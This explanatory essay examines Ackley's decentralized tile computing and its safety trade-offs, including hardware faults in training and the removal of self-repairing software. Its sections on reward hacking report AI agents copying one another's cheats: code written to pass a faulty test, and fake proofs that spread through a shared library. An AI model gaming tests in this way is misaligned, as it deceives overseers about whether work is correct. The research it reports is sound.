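Ackley is also vague about how such a system would learn. The 2039 paper's motto for software is "Don't try to solve it; just make things better", with many small agents each choosing whichever action seems most likely to help. This requires somebody to define "better". For sorting, Ackley defined it himself by deciding that large numbers belong at the bottom. Defining it is much harder for a system meant to hold a conversation or give medical advice.

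Baby Dooper, a fictional toy, is Ackley's most detailed description of learning on tiles. A child rocks the toy to show approval and shakes it to show disapproval. Each gesture releases atoms that move through the toy's memory until they reach a weak link, which they strengthen or reverse. The toy runs on about 130,000 sites and learns patterns and sounds, but its core method comes from a paper that Ackley made up for the story.

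In Ackley's experiments with Littman, simulated creatures inherited feelings and learned from them. Ackley reports that combining evolution and learning was beneficial in the long run, but it also produced "perversities", including cannibalism and prey that loved their predators. Nobody had programmed these preferences. An AI ecosystem that evolved its own goals could go wrong in a similar way, and the people managing it might not notice until the behaviour had spread.

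A large learning system also needs a way to determine which of its many parts to change after a mistake. The Boltzmann machine does this partly locally, since each connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins. But the whole network has to switch together between a phase with training data and a phase without it. The Movable Feast Machine has no global clock to coordinate that switch, and Ackley's published designs don't include another way to do it.

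## Would decentralized, self-repairing AI be more capable or safer?

Nobody has trained a competitive AI system on hardware like Ackley's, while large neural networks on conventional chips keep getting more capable. The best evidence for his approach is the brain, which learns with noisy parts, no central clock and about 20 watts of power. It proves that intelligence can work this way, but gives engineers little idea how to build it. There is better data on whether the undetected errors that Ackley describes in his scaling argument have started to hold back conventional training.

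### Hardware faults in large training runs

The largest training runs are already big enough for undetected errors to be routine. Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics processors. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from visible hardware failures, but Meta traced six to undetected errors, which chip engineers call silent data corruption. That is one for every 3.5 million processor-hours, about 280,000 times the rate assumed earlier to illustrate the scaling argument. The real rate is probably higher, since the count leaves out errors that nobody traced. In its first report on the Gemini models, in 2023, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

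Error-correcting codes miss some of these faults, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues say such faults usually come from latent defects, which cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. A company can remove machines it knows are unhealthy, but a healthy one may become faulty later. The researchers found that wrong values were generally rare, though some were off by large factors.

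*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. The run may visibly go off course, or it may finish normally but produce a slightly worse model. The researchers' protection method kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were sparse, and it kept training on course under dense faults that made an unprotected run diverge.

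So far these faults seem to slow larger training runs without preventing them. Meta's processors still spent over 90% of the 54 days on useful training. But up to 18 minutes were lost per interruption, and a run ten times larger, with the same failure rate per processor and recovery time, could lose about half its time. Builders of larger runs therefore need better hardware or faster recovery, and Ackley's indefinite scalability is meant to avoid this repeated re-engineering. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes these interruptions as a possible "key bottleneck" for future training.

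Determinism also helps engineers find the faults. Google's team tracked down bad chips by repeating the same calculation and looking for a different answer, which works only if fault-free machines always give the same answer. Events in the Movable Feast Machine happen in random order, so two runs would differ even without a fault, and its programmers would need some other way to find a tile that was producing errors without warning.

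### What exact copies gain and lose

Geoffrey Hinton, Ackley's doctoral supervisor, has considered a more radical way of giving up determinism. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) he described "mortal computation", in which a neural network learns to use the quirks of one particular piece of cheap, low-power analog hardware. What it learns doesn't work on any other piece, so it is lost when that hardware fails.

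By 2023, Hinton was arguing in talks such as "Two Paths to Intelligence" that digital computation might be the better route to intelligence, despite using much more energy. A thousand identical copies of a model can each process a different thousandth of the data. Each copy computes changes to its connections, the copies average these changes, and all of them apply the result. Every copy then benefits from the data the others processed. Two brains can't do this because their connections don't match, so one person has to teach another through words and examples, which is far slower.

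Ackley's own early research supports Hinton here. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes an experiment in which Ackley and Michael Littman evolved about a million small programs on a computer with 16,000 processors. Each program had an inherited version of its code and a working version that changed during its lifetime. In one run, parents passed on the inherited version, as animals do, and in the other they passed on the working version, including any improvements. The second run produced solutions almost twice as good, at least on the complicated problems the researchers tried. Ackley said evolution doesn't work this way because "nature is stuck on chemicals. We're not."

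Tiles are digital, so a program in the Movable Feast Machine can also copy what it has learned to a neighboring tile. Ackley's design therefore gives up much less of the ability to share learning than Hinton's mortal computer would. Pooling is harder, because averaging the changes from a thousand distant copies would mean moving them all across the grid.

Pooling spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. If one processor produces a wrong number during training, it enters the average that every copy uses. Averaging over a thousand copies makes a small error harmless, but a single flipped bit in a standard 32-bit number can multiply it by more than 10³⁸, which no realistic number of copies could average away. Engineers can limit the damage by capping the size of each update. A weakness in what the model has learned leaves every copy open to the same attack, and engineers have no equally easy fix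 for that.

A company could train five different models and let the copies of each one pool what they learn. That would preserve some diversity, but training five models of the same size would cost roughly five times as much as training one. Hinton's argument seems right about capability. Whether the extra diversity is worth the money depends on how much damage one shared flaw could do.

### Goals that nobody chose

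In 1991 Ackley and Littman published a simulation of creatures that looked for food and avoided predators on a grid. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that each creature had two small neural networks. The first judged how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life, while the second chose its moves and could learn. After a move, the creature compared its new situation with the previous one and adjusted the second network to favour moves that had improved its situation.

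Offspring inherited the judging network and the starting version of the moving network, with some mutations, but not what their parents had learned. A creature that ate enough could reproduce, and one that starved or met a predator died. The experimenters set no score for the creatures to maximise.

Populations that could both evolve and learn survived longest on average. Those that could only learn survived almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner. Inherited goals were therefore useful, but they also led to the cannibalism and predator-loving prey that Ackley called "perversities". A creature that inherits a liking for being near predators will learn to move towards them.

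Mitchell and Forrest describe a pattern with food that may explain how such a goal survived selection. Early creatures had to learn to approach food, so selection preserved the judgement that being near food was good. Later creatures were born approaching it, so their survival no longer depended on the judgement, and it began to vary among them. In the same way, a liking for predators could spread among prey that were born to run away. Their behaviour would look normal until they had lived long enough to learn from their own preferences, or until conditions changed.

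Researchers still use simulations like this. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) study where fear comes from by letting the rewards of both prey and predators evolve.

The 1991 experiment ran on ordinary computers with very simple creatures, so it doesn't test the Movable Feast Machine. The programs Ackley has demonstrated there mostly do what he wrote them to do, and the danger would come from letting them evolve. Central training doesn't prevent unwanted goals either. Companies choose what to reward and still get models that cheat. But a company that finds such a problem can retrain one model and replace every copy it runs. In an ecosystem of evolving programs, each lineage might have a different problem.

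### How cheating spreads between AI agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to cheat and could stop and report the fault. Those that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

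Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

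In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The record may have encouraged agents by showing them a method that worked, even when the method was labeled as one not to use.

The experiment closest to Ackley's concerns used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from only six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

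Some agents cheated without seeing the planted cheater's code. Eleven percent of a network's 191 free agents is about 21, but only six could see that code in that first round. The others may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail it cheated, although they had seen no cheating. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the network experiment.

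Cheating should spread more slowly through a network with purely local links. In Vaid's clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, only 36 other agents were within three steps of the planted cheater, whereas nearly 190 could be in a network with random links. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. Ackley would expect a difference in that direction, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

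Warnings worked well if they came early. When honest agents in the networks told their neighbours that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In a separate team experiment, an automatic check shared by the whole team made local correction much weaker. After identical warnings, 20% of agents used an unlabelled cheat, but 82% used one that the check had accepted.

Something similar happened in a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a library that all the agents used, so others looking for good techniques found the fake proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid notes that some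 agents reported the cheating but had no tools to stop it. Ackley's machine has no library that every program can read, so a trick like this would have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

All of these agents ran on large, centrally trained models, so the results are evidence about how such agents interact locally but don't test Ackley's architecture. They offer some support for diversity. All the agents in the network experiment used the same OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed network might limit the spread of cheating better, but Vaid didn't test one. Another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so it may be hard to know in advance which models would resist copying them.

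### Stopping software that repairs itself

Self-repair makes harmful software harder to remove for the same reason that it makes useful software reliable. Ackley's data switch regrew after the experimenters reset three of its four tiles, so anyone who wanted to delete it would have had to clear all four. Suppose an attempt to clear a tile works 99% of the time, and a program can regrow from any tile where the attempt fails. The chance of removing it from n tiles is then:

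chance of complete removal = 0.99ⁿ

That is 96% for four tiles but only about one in 23,000 for a thousand. Here Ackley's scaling argument works against the operator trying to clean the machine. The operator also has to clear all the tiles at about the same time, or the program will spread back into the clean ones. Indefinite scalability makes that difficult, because it rules out any reset that reaches the whole machine at once.

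The grid does make it easier to isolate a program. Tiles connect only to the tiles beside them, so a square of a million tiles has 4,000 connections to the rest of the machine. Cutting those would trap the program inside. An infected computer on the internet can contact almost any other, so there is no similar border to cut. The owner of a small group of tiles can also unplug them.

Isolation would still require somebody to notice the problem in time, know where the program had spread and have the authority to disconnect other people's tiles. It would also fail if the program had already used an ordinary network to reach another group of tiles. Ackley proposes rules under which programs limit their own growth and die cleanly. These would help with accidents but not with a program that ignored them.

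Correcting an evolved system may be as hard as stopping it. *Out of Control* describes how Ackley edited the genes of some successful simulated creatures to let them use resources they had overlooked. Individually, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those of the unedited creatures. Ackley thought the edited creatures wouldn't last more than 300 generations. "It's tough accepting that we can't figure out what's best in the long run," he told a conference. This is one anecdote about a toy world, but it suggests that occasional improvements may be a poor way to manage an AI ecosystem.

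Central control has a clear advantage here, because a company can switch off or replace every copy of a model on its own servers. People have to trust the company to notice the problem and act on it, and the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded. For a single dangerous system, though, it is better to have an off switch than not, even if somebody might fail to use it.

### Who would own the tiles

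In 2021 Mark Hurst of Creative Good objected that decentralized technology can still end up under corporate control. If tiles succeed, he expected a large company either to absorb the project or, more likely, to copy the idea and dare Ackley to sue. He pointed to the web, which enthusiasts in the 1990s promised would liberate people because no computer would be in charge of it. Hurst considers the web arguably more centralized than any other political or economic system, and he blames a lack of regulation, which left it open to companies such as Facebook and Google.

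Ackley's designs suggest a partial answer. The early web let anyone run a server, but most people only visited other people's servers and left their data there. In ccr, Ackley's social network, users ran their own worlds. Tiles also don't need global addresses, so no company could gain power by controlling the supply of addresses. Ackley's proposal that the law should treat personal machines as part of their owner's body responds most directly to Hurst's complaint about regulation. But legislators and courts would have to grant that protection, and they could also grant it to owners of ordinary laptops.

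The history of ccr also counts against Ackley. He began it well before Facebook launched, but people overwhelmingly chose company-run services. Such services save users the work of maintaining a server, and people tend to join the network their friends already use. Tiles wouldn't change either reason.

AI makes independence even harder, because few people could afford to train a capable model. Someone with a few tiles at home would probably run a model trained by a large company, if such a model could run on tiles. They could choose when to use it and what data to give it, but the company would still have decided what the model learned.
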